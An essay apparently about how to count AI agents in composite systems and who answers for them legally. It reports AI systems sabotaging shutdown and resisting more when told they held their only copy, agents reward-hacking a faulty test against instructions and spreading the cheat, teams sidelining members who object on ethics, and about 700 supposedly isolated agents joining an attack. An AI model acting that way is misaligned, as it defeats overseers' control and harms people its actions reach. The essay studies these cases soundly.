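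Total value was the researchers' measure, and nobody told the agents how much each job counted toward it, so these results don't show that groups failed to achieve their own goals. With the token budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four users to 16. Good group results also did not require agents to be cooperative. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

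Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to create the most value overall. Teams with a lead did better at every size, and with a further instruction to rank jobs by value, they beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. The aim of maximising total value therefore came from the lead's prompt, and the teams without a lead show little sign of having it. In the clinic, no lead was necessary. Giving every agent stricter standing instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. This improvement is better explained by a goal that each agent now had than by a goal of the team.

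### Counting bundles of beliefs and desires

Arbel and colleagues propose using goals to decide how many agents there are. Under their principle of psychological individuation, they count AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Two instances belong to one agent under this principle if their beliefs and desires work together to produce actions, regardless of which models they run on or where the computing happens.

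Arbel and colleagues illustrate the idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose neither twin minds which of them gets what she wants, as long as one does. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free. Arbel and colleagues think the law should then treat the twins as a single agent and punish both.

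The second case shows whom to punish more clearly than it shows how many agents there are. Two parents may both want only for their child to be happy, and a threat to one may fail to deter the other. They are still two agents, because they may disagree about what will make the child happy and get in each other's way. The principle requires a bundle of beliefs as well as desires, but the case specifies only that the twins share desires.

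Some goals also refer to whoever has them, and Arbel and colleagues call these indexical. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two instances with the prompt "help the user" have the same goal if each wants the user to get help, but different goals if each wants to be the one that helps. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves, but the added sentence might simply have made survival more prominent. Telling the models about a thousand surviving copies would help separate the two explanations.

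### The circle and three ways out

The principle seems circular. It tells us to group actions by the goals behind them, but we infer an agent's goals from its actions, so we must already know which actions are its own. Suppose the orchestrator writes "buy" and the supplier reviewer writes "reject". This could be a disagreement between two agents or a conflict within one, and the text would be the same either way. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can mislead, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

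Coherence cannot settle how to divide a system into agents, because we can always make the agents more coherent by making them smaller. A single vote never contradicts itself, so the most coherent division would treat every output as a separate agent.

One way out is to work out the boundaries and the goals together. We guess a boundary, ascribe a goal to what is inside it, predict what will happen, and redraw the boundary if the prediction fails. Every additional agent should count against a proposal, so that splitting a system is justified only if it improves the predictions enough. The formal tests of collective agency described earlier can check a guess once we have made it. The reasoning is still circular in a sense, but new evidence can correct it at any point. The method's weakness is that two different divisions may predict equally well.

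Another approach is to start from causes. Arbel and colleagues draw on a view they trace to John Locke, on which mental states belong to one thinker if they tend to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states typically do. We can work out which pieces of information jointly affect which actions before deciding what anyone wants. In the purchasing system, a court record about Northgate and the request may combine inside the supplier reviewer's context, and only a vote and a reason come out. That suggests a boundary around the context.

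The method works less well for a swarm whose messages carry all information to every instance, and Arbel and colleagues say the bundles are very difficult to find there. People at a meeting also change one another's minds without merging into one person. A person can doubt what a colleague says, but acts on their own beliefs without first having to accept them. If an orchestrator checks a subagent's report before using it, the report is more like a colleague's testimony. If it acts on every report automatically, the boundary between orchestrator and subagent matters less.

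The remaining option is to create boundaries between agents instead of discovering them. Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need for their goals. This would give the managers a reason to share control only with AIs that shared their goals, and an A-corp whose managers chose badly would waste its resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive in the long run to pursue coherent goals, so the law could count A-corps without first solving the philosophical problem of how to count agents.

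This avoids the circularity because the AIs sort themselves into groups, and they may know more about each other's goals than outsiders do. But the argument depends on competition having had time to work, so a young A-corp might still contain several factions. It also doesn't help with the purchasing system, which owns nothing and didn't choose its reviewers.

### Members that change in company

A group may behave differently from a single instance because the group has acquired a goal, or because each member behaves differently around others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, and compared single models with pairs and groups of three. Solo models reasoned about the dilemma and rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7. Group members,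 all copies of one model, were told to work towards a shared judgment. They discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each reflected on it privately.

Groups were more willing than individual models to sacrifice one person for others when the dilemma involved direct personal harm. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8. The effect appeared in all six models, although in GPT-4.1 it was significant only for groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

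The researchers measured individual members' ratings, so the result shows that discussion changed the members, not that a group had its own goal of saving the most lives. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences, but Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall consequences, which counts against such a goal. The change may not even require a group, since a single instance that argued with itself for six rounds might change its ratings too.

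*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a far larger effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

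Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When solo agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team members worked without it, 4 of 68 did. Among team members who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

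Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat reduced cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84.

These teams had no joint product to aim at, even though they look as if they had adopted a policy of cheating. Each agent worked on a private copy of the task and submitted its own code. The tendency to cheat also seems to have been stored mainly in each agent's context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and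 32%. If cheating had been the team's goal, it should have persisted more strongly after an agent was replaced.

Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Habits spread this way without needing a plan. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Neighbours therefore influenced how agents behaved, but much more for some models than for others.

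### An organisation that works around objections

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better candidate for a goal that belongs to a whole team. It compares single instances with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which profit or efficiency conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on American enforcement cases, such as raising a bank's profits from loans. The other two were building a news recommender when false stories drew the most views, and writing a policy for which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment was expensive.

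AI graders scored the consulting proposals for business value and for adherence to principles that Anthropic has published for Claude. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. All scores were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teams differed from single instances as follows.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
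|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis policy | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single instances refused the consulting jobs more often than teams did, and refusals received high ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the gap between single instances and teams for Opus 4.1. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams' work lower (0.38 compared with 0.72). Two GPT models showed no general gap.

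The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an instance that only had to produce a financial forecast seldom considered whether the plan was fair. An instance working alone had the whole problem in view. Second, when some instances raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, others stopped emailing them and sent their contributions to more willing colleagues. The final proposal left the objections out.

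We would expect a system with its own goal to keep working towards a result after losing a member. But the goal of a profitable proposal came from the client's request, and every instance's role served it. An instance that needed a forecast had a reason to write to whoever would provide one. Many such choices could exclude the instances that objected, even if none of the others intended to produce an unethical plan. Making a profit was therefore the client's goal, shared among the members, while the loss of ethical limits was probably a regular outcome of dividing the work. Changing the model nearly removed the ethics gap in two of the three settings, which also suggests that much of the effect depended on what the members were like.

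The evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case that is even harder to count. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. They look like separate agents if we go by their assignments, but they acted more like parts of something larger.

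### A replacement test for the purchasing system

The company could find the source of the system's preference for Northgate by changing one thing at a time, because each possible source would produce a different result. It should first run practice requests in which all three suppliers make equally good offers, and swap the suppliers' names between offers to check that the system is not responding to some real advantage.

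| Source of the preference | Change that should end it | Change that it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Asking for laptops from any supplier | Moving every instance to another model |
| The script | Listing the suppliers in random order | Replacing all three reviewers |
| The model | Moving every instance to another maker's model | Replacing one reviewer |
| The delivery record | Giving all suppliers the same record | Replacing one reviewer |
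| The orchestrator alone | Replacing the orchestrator | Replacing all three reviewers |
| The system as a whole | No change to a single part | Replacing any one part |

Replacing one reviewer gives limited information about whose goal it is. Reviewers can't propose a supplier, so they can favour Northgate only by rejecting its rivals, and it takes two rejections to block an order. If exactly two reviewers reject the rivals, replacing either of them ends the pattern, but if all three do, replacing one changes nothing, even though the system as a whole has no such goal. The company should therefore also replace reviewers in pairs and then all together. It should check that the new reviewers are as competent as the old ones, because a careless reviewer might approve the rivals for no good reason.

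The next test is to change the script, starting with the order of the supplier list. If the system chooses Northgate only when Northgate comes first, the preference comes from the order of the list. The company might also require three approvals instead of two. An orchestrator that has the goal of getting Northgate chosen may then write proposals that address the strictest reviewer's usual complaints, while one without that goal may move on to another supplier after a rejection.

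The company would learn more by removing Northgate from the order form without forbidding purchases from it. If the ten orders simply followed from the delivery record, the system should turn to the supplier with the next best record. If something in the system is aiming at Northgate, it may look for a way around the form, perhaps by proposing a reseller that stocks Northgate's laptops. The company would then have to check whether the goal is the supplier or only its laptops, which it could do by having a rival offer identical machines.

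If the system keeps returning to Northgate, the company should repeat the trial with a new orchestrator on a different model. If the system then stops returning to Northgate, the goal was the old orchestrator's. If it continues, the company should also clear the notes file, because a line such as "always use Northgate" could outlast the orchestrators that act on it without being a goal of the whole system, like the self-copying note described earlier.

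The case that the goal belongs to the whole system would be much stronger if several parts protected it. For example, the orchestrator might restore the line after someone deleted it, the reviewers might send back proposals that departed from it, and new instances might take up the same work when the company replaced the old ones. The system should also pass the earlier test of giving up a means that no longer serves the goal, for instance by dropping Northgate if its laptops became unreliable.

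The purchasing system as described would probably not get that far, because nothing in it checks the notes file for missing lines. Replacing one part or making one edit to the file would most likely stop the orders from Northgate. The company could then identify which part had produced the preference, and would have no reason to attribute the preference to the whole system as well.

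## Who answers for what a composite system does

Suppose the company pays Northgate in advance for forty laptops, and Northgate goes bankrupt without delivering any. The company might trace the preference for Northgate to one line of the script or one tendency of the orchestrator, which an engineer could then fix. But knowing what to fix doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

Causal responsibility depends on what made a difference to the outcome. Two reviewers approved the deal and one rejected it, so a change in either approval would have stopped the order. If all three had approved, no single vote would have made a difference, but the three together would have. The employee's request and Northgate's managers were also causes.

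Moral responsibility is narrower, because it requires someone who could have known better and acted otherwise. The notes file may have helped to cause the purchase, but it makes no sense to blame a file. Legal responsibility means having to pay or accept a penalty, and it often doesn't require blame. The company has to honour its contracts even if all its staff took reasonable care. An engineer who ignored a colleague's warning about the script, on the other hand, might deserve blame but have no legal liability.

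Responsibility for what a composite system does depends only partly on how many agents the system contains. An engineer can trace the causes of its behaviour using a list of its parts. Blame requires at least one agent that is fit to be blamed. A court needs a defendant that the law recognises, but the defendant need not be an agent. Maritime law, for example, allows claims against ships.

### Responsibility gaps

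Sometimes we cannot fairly hold any person responsible for a harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. In the interview by Franklin and Rachman, List asks whether harm from an AI system in such a case is like harm from an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame and nobody has to pay, or whether society should find a way to close the gap.

Some apparent gaps in responsibility exist only because nobody can prove who was at fault, and better records would help. More logging doesn't help if the records are already complete and show that everyone acted reasonably. Perhaps the employee asked for laptops, the engineer wrote a sensible voting rule, the model's maker tested the model, and the loss came from how the request, the rule and the model interacted.

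Companies produced such gaps long before AI did. List and Pettit's example, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987 and drowned nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no individual whose fault seemed to match the disaster. List and Pettit argue that a company can itself be fit to be held responsible. They set three conditions for any agent:

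- It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options morally.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A company can meet these conditions because its members can put a moral question on the agenda and its board can act on the answer. The purchasing system is further from meeting them. If one supplier used forced labour, the choice of supplier would matter morally, and any of the reviewers could probably explain why. But none of them is prompted to consider the question, and the script only counts votes. The reviewers may be capable of moral judgment, but the system has no way to apply that judgment to the order unless it adds, for example, an ethics reviewer with a veto.

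In a 2021 paper on group agency and AI, List recommended that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. It is much easier to check whether such an arrangement exists than whether a system functions as a moral agent.

Corporate liability gives victims someone to claim from when no employee, manager or director is individually liable. Some countries have extended it from civil to criminal cases. It works because a company has assets to lose, usually still exists when the case reaches court, and can change how it operates afterwards. The purchasing system has no assets, and its contexts close after each order. List points out that a court can strip a company of its assets, but that the equivalent for an AI system is unclear. This hardly matters in the laptop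 case, because the company that runs the system can bear the loss. Cases are harder when a system has several owners, or no owner anyone can find.

### The home network

Arbel and colleagues designed their story about a household's internet connection to be one of the harder cases. The homeowner taps "Yes" to a faster connection and declines to read the technical details. The seventeen copies of the assistant, a future Claude, consult a service that runs on a future GPT model, while small, cheap, open-source Qwen models survey the routers nearby. The Qwen models consult MeshBoost, a network-mapping service. At some point, one of the AIs in this chain commits a felony under American law by entering default passwords on other people's routers, including a defence contractor's.

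By the time the FBI arrives, the Qwens no longer exist. MeshBoost claims that its AIs only relay data from users. The logs show that a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the connections, and nobody admits to running it.

The investigators first need what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from an AI's action to the person or firm answerable for it. Suppose a stranger removed the safeguards from a GPT instance and told it to take over home networks, and it started fifteen Qwen instances that tricked an uninvolved Claude instance. Without the link, the investigators would suspect the homeowner or Anthropic. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, and the law requires them to identify their customers. Even careful users of AI agents have a reason to obscure the link, since they could be held responsible if something goes wrong. Starting a new instance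 is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Thick identity divides AI entities into lasting agents, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty can reach the agent that made the decision. Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why thin identity is not enough. First, the person linked to the AI may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Second, even a careful person may be unable to foresee what an AI agent will do, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

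They compare this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. It would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the employee knows the plan and can prevent the murders by not committing them. Managers can't read minds or watch everyone.

The comparison supports punishing whoever is best placed to prevent a harm. But the employee has a body, savings and a life outside Wal-Mart to lose, while a Qwen instance that exists for twenty minutes has none of these. The law can deter an AI agent directly only if there is something that lasts until the penalty is imposed and that the penalty can make worse off.

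### Twins and fines

The example of the identical twins Anna and Betty, introduced earlier as a puzzle about counting, is meant to show that a penalty works only if it follows the structure of goals. Suppose Betty can gain $100 by cheating, the fine is $150, and each twin has enough savings to pay it. The table shows how cheating turns out by the twins' own standards.

| What the twins care about | Fine Anna only | Fine Betty only | Fine both |
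|---|---|---|---|
| Each cares only about her own money | +100 for Betty | −50 for Betty | −50 for Betty |
| Both care only how the better-off twin does | +100 | +100 | −50 |
| Both care about their combined money | −50 | −50 | −200 |

In the first row, fining both twins would stop Betty but would also punish an innocent person. In the second row, fining one twin never works, because the twins can move the $100 to the other twin before the court collects.

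Arbel and colleagues discuss only the first two cases, but the third seems important for AI. Twins who care about their combined money lose $50 whichever of them pays, so a court can deter them without knowing which one cheated or whether they are one agent or two. The number of agents matters for deterrence only when a penalty might not affect what the wrongdoer cares about.

Courts sometimes have to rule without knowing who is responsible. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not tell identical twins apart and neither would admit to being the father. The court ordered both to pay child support.

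Likewise, if all seventeen Claudes want only for the household to have a faster connection, shutting down the one that broke into a router is no deterrent, because the other sixteen can finish the job. If each instead wants to be the one that helps, shutting it down would frustrate its goal. The prompts and the model could be the same in both cases, so the investigators could not use them to tell which penalty would work.

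### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, the company described earlier that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Many American states let the owners of a limited liability company stay anonymous, but an A-corp would have to disclose its owners. Its authority would work through digital keys:

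1. A public registry lists the A-corp, its human owners and a public key for checking its signatures.
2. An AI manager receives the matching private key. Whatever it signs counts in law as the A-corp's act.
3. The manager issues tokens, which are permissions limited by time, amount or type of action. One Claude might inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might spend up to $100. The GPT service might only view the settings and give advice.
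4. A bank or supplier checks each signature against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second. An action outside the token's limits fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures from the token to the private key, and from there to the owners.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise its AI workers as separate from it. Its owners would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could hold them liable for more if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the harm themselves.

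For registered AIs, this would largely solve the problem of thin identity. But a signature shows which key approved an action, not who was behind it. If the Qwens trick Claude into signing, the trail leads to Claude's A-corp, whose owners would have to show that someone else had tricked Claude. An AI that breaks into a router without using a token leaves no trail.

Arbel and colleagues therefore think that registration should eventually be compulsory for AIs that act in public, and that businesses should have to check credentials. Market pressure would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and people who buy illegal goods would rather nobody checked credentials.

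Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself, because managers have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A manager that gives the private key to the wrong AI cannot sue to get the A-corp's money back. Arbel and colleagues imagine one Claude instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another instructed to book one to Copenhagen. The first controls an A-corp that the second is trying to join. The first can let the second research cars to the airport, then book one, and can extend its powers only as trust grows.

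If the manager mistakenly gives a rival full control, each of them has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the A-corp soon fails. Arbel and colleagues call this sorting a market for personal identity.

### Would the sorting work?

The argument works only if AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues point out that even bacteria swim away from toxins, and they have published a simulation in which readers can watch language models react to changing legal penalties. A capable agent plausibly takes a fine into account if it knows about the fine and the fine would obstruct its goal. But a fine can come too late to do that. If an agent has to improve a connection by noon, its goal is unaffected when a court empties an account three months later. Vaid's experiments on cheating also give some reason for doubt, since cheating spread even when a reviewer rejected it. Rejection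 is milder than a fine, but it was immediate and visible.

It also requires that agents need resources, which is hard to dispute, since no AI runs without computing power. But an agent needs them only until it has reached its goal, so the threat of losing them works best on agents with long-term or open-ended goals, which are also the agents people have most reason to worry about.

Limited liability weakens the threat further. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 can earn $5,000 from a scheme that has a 10% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, for an expected harm of $20,000. The A-corp can lose only the $15,000 it would have after the profit, so its expected loss is $1,500 and its expected net gain is $3,500. A perfectly coherent and rational A-corp would go ahead. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would help, and Arbel and colleagues are willing to consider unlimited liability if experience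 shows it is needed.

Incentives can sort AIs only if the AIs can also tell who shares their goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a Claude might discover its goals by introspection and infer that an exact copy has the same ones. Such self-knowledge calls for caution, because models in the experiments adopted whatever identity their prompt assigned. Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs may judge themselves and each other poorly, and rely on selection to remove the A-corps that make these mistakes.

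But incoherence is only one of many things that affect survival. Many human companies with feuding departments have lasted for decades because they had one good product or a rich owner, and an A-corp could survive in the same way. Selection also doesn't favour harmless goals over harmful ones, except to the extent that the law penalises the harm.

Arbel and colleagues concede two further difficulties in footnotes. First, if the managers' goals differ from the owner's, the owner may take out all the money and close the A-corp, so the managers have less reason to save. They reply that a sensible owner might pay AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. Second, AIs might set up a separate A-corp for every instance. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and observe that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries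 to talk to its customers. But companies do create subsidiaries to isolate risky activities, and the $10,000 A-corp shows why that could be profitable.

The shared account seems to be the most robust part of the proposal. If every AI in an A-corp depends on the same money to pursue its goals, they are in the same position as the twins in the table's third row. A fine would affect all of them, even if the A-corp never became a single agent with coherent goals.

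### Three objections and their replies

Arbel and colleagues first consider the objection that they are treating AIs as people with desires and fears. They reply that they use "want" only for behaviour that tends to bring something about, and that a penalty only has to change behaviour and doesn't have to hurt. This is a fair answer, but it means that whether penalties deter has to be tested for each system. The purchasing system's script, for example, would count votes the same way however large the fine.

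Another worry is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do as it likes. A-corps would help it collect resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that misaligned AIs would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp's assets are at least visible and within reach of the courts. A legal way to become rich also makes rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist a rogue, and managers would develop tools for monitoring their subagents, which people could use to monitor the managers.

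These replies are more convincing for an AI of moderate power than for the one in the objection, which waits until no court can stop it. Help from other A-corps also depends on their having different goals. If thousands of them ran on the same model, a flaw from training might lead many to rebel at the same time. Elsewhere in their article, Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to train models in varied ways, so that the models don't all end up with the same goals.

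The last objection is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy and gradually push people aside. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money, keep AIs out of critical sectors, or tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record. These measures depend on people keeping political control while AIs gain economic power, which is a lot to assume given that human-run companies already spend heavily on lobbying.

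### The case for people and firms alone

Many legal scholars think none of this is necessary. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among *human beings*" when AI does good or harm. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Balkin treat AI programs as risky things that people use, and would judge those people by objective standards such as reasonable care. On this view, nobody has to count AI agents, because AI agents are never held responsible.

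The best argument for the view is that liability can work without anyone understanding the AI system. In the scheme with an expected harm of $20,000 and a profit of $5,000, a solvent owner who had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $15,000, and so would have good reason to call the scheme off. The owner doesn't need to predict the AI's decisions, only to know roughly how often such systems cause damage, which insurers are good at estimating. The owner can then choose a safer model, narrow the system's permissions or not use it at all.

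This answers much of the Wal-Mart argument. An employee has private savings and can go to prison, so punishing the employee adds something to punishing Wal-Mart. An A-corp has only what its owners put in and what it earns for them, so a fine on it is largely a fine on the owners, with a limit on how much they can lose. One could see the A-corp more as a way to lower the liability of people who use AIs than as a new way to hold AIs to account.

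Sharing liability among several firms doesn't require counting agents either. In the home-network case, a court could try to establish what each company's system did, or it could hold all the companies liable and let them divide the damages by contract. The court needs logs and the operators' names, which are both part of thin identity.

Other arguments for the view have held up less well. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that legal personhood had little appeal because AI agents were too limited and needed to consult humans too often. Arbel and colleagues call this dated, and OpenAI's work on the fluid problem supports them, even though staff sometimes stepped in. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl (not the Riedl of the guessing game) argued in the same year that technical and commercial systems already constrain what agents can do, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that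 deploy them. The attack that METR investigated undermines their claim about constraints, because hundreds of agents got past the barriers that should have isolated them. But it supports their claim about responsibility, since people could tell that OpenAI was running the agents without deciding how many there were.

The view is weakest where there is no solvent person to hold liable. The translation system described earlier, with its own account and copies, might go on trading after its creator had died or disappeared. To stop any harm it caused, a court would have to act on the system's own assets, and would need to know which copies shared them. Arbel and colleagues also argue that making people pay for harms they could not practicably have prevented is unfair and deters nothing. It may be unfair, but it still affects whether people deploy the system at all.

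For the purchasing system, holding people and firms responsible seems to be enough. The company chose the system, profits from it and can switch it off, so the company should answer to outsiders for what the system does. Whether the company then blames an engineer or claims money back from the model's maker depends on its contracts and records.

### AI-run companies in law

Lynn LoPucki took a much darker view of companies run by software in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). As Arbel and colleagues summarise it, LoPucki thought these companies would be useful mostly for crime and argued for banning them. One fear was that they would move to whichever place regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries control things these companies need, such as access to American markets and computing power. This reply is persuasive for a company that wants to sell openly in the United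 States, but less so for one that deals only with criminals.

Lawmakers have so far taken small steps towards such companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" with liability of their own. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions through software rules, usually on a blockchain. Delaware still requires the directors of a corporation to be human. Arbel and colleagues regard the DAO laws as a precedent for letting software govern a company, but reject the anonymity that often comes with blockchains.

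Argentina has considered going much further. In 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would create a new kind of company. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it a "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots could run the company, which could hold assets, sign contracts and have no human shareholders. Its most autonomous form, modelled on a DAO, would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The general definition of a company in the government's draft still begins with "one or more persons" who contribute to a business and share its profits and losses (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, *Ley General de Sociedades*, 2026).

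Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The bill then stalled. The governing party revived the committee debate in August despite continuing criticism (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026).

Later that month the government conceded the main point. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced changes that would rule out a company with no human involvement. An automated company would need a natural or legal person responsible for it and at least one legal person on its board competent to control the automated systems. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*,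 also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title includes "human responsibility".

The Argentine government's plan was still a proposal at the end of September, and iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026) reported alarm among AI experts. In the interview published on October 21, Franklin still described Argentina as "considering" AI-run corporations.

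The August changes move the bill towards the view that people and firms should answer for AI. But a legal person can be a company, so unless the final text requires a human being behind the company, one company could answer for another, and a victim might have to search through several to find anyone who could pay.

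## What to evaluate and whom to oversee

If the company is responsible for what its purchasing system does, it has good reason to test the system before trusting it with money. The model's maker has probably published test results, and the company could test one reviewer by itself in an afternoon, but neither is a test of the whole system.

### What a test score belongs to

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that a score means little unless the tester declares which parts belong to the thing under test (the candidate boundary) and whether everything outside it stays the same or is deliberately varied (the condition policy). Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both used the same prompts, tools and memory, the gap is evidence about the models, at least in that setup. If each had its own scaffold, the gap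 is evidence only about the two complete systems, which was Rombaut's complaint about earlier comparisons of coding agents.

An evaluation of the purchasing system could test at least three things: the model, a single reviewer with its prompt and tools, or the whole system. A result for the model may not hold for the reviewer. The same weights can give different outputs on different serving software, and in a long task one small difference can change every later step. Some providers filter requests before the model receives them, so a tester may record a failure caused by the filter rather than the model. When the history outgrows the model's context, the scaffold determines which parts to drop, and a reviewer can't consider a late delivery if the record of it has been dropped.

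The boundary also determines what counts as a change of conditions. When we evaluate a model, rewriting a prompt is a fair way to test whether its score is robust. But the purchasing system includes its prompts, so rewriting one produces a different system to evaluate.

Testing the reviewers individually isn't enough to predict how the system will perform either. Suppose each of the three reviewers, tested alone, wrongly approves 20% of bad proposals, and the script buys if at least two approve. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the system wrongly approves about 10%. If all three approve the same bad proposals, it approves 20%. If every bad proposal that one reviewer approves is also approved by exactly one other, it approves 30%. If no two approve the same bad proposal, it approves none. Independence would be an optimistic assumption even for a panel of different models. Reid and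 colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A good score for the system doesn't show that its parts are good, since one strict reviewer may be making up for a careless orchestrator. Similarly, explaining why that reviewer voted for a supplier doesn't explain why the orchestrator proposed it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for explaining model outputs, developed mainly for static models, fall short for systems that plan over many steps.

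The argument about boundaries mainly concerns performance comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues leave its extension to safety tests for further study. Safety testers often care more about rare failures than about fair rankings, but they still need to know what they tested. For example, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but made contact anyway. Any score from a run like that describes a network of instances, even if the testers intended to measure something else.

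### When a team is less safe than one instance

Shen and colleagues had found that teams of Claude instances could behave less ethically than one instance of the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and possible remedies. They tested five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, on the same kinds of task, and every member of a team ran on the same model.

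In the sepsis task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat. They have 400 example records, and the researchers test the program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. No program can do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445 even if all the others are discharged. The agents therefore have to choose between safety and cost.

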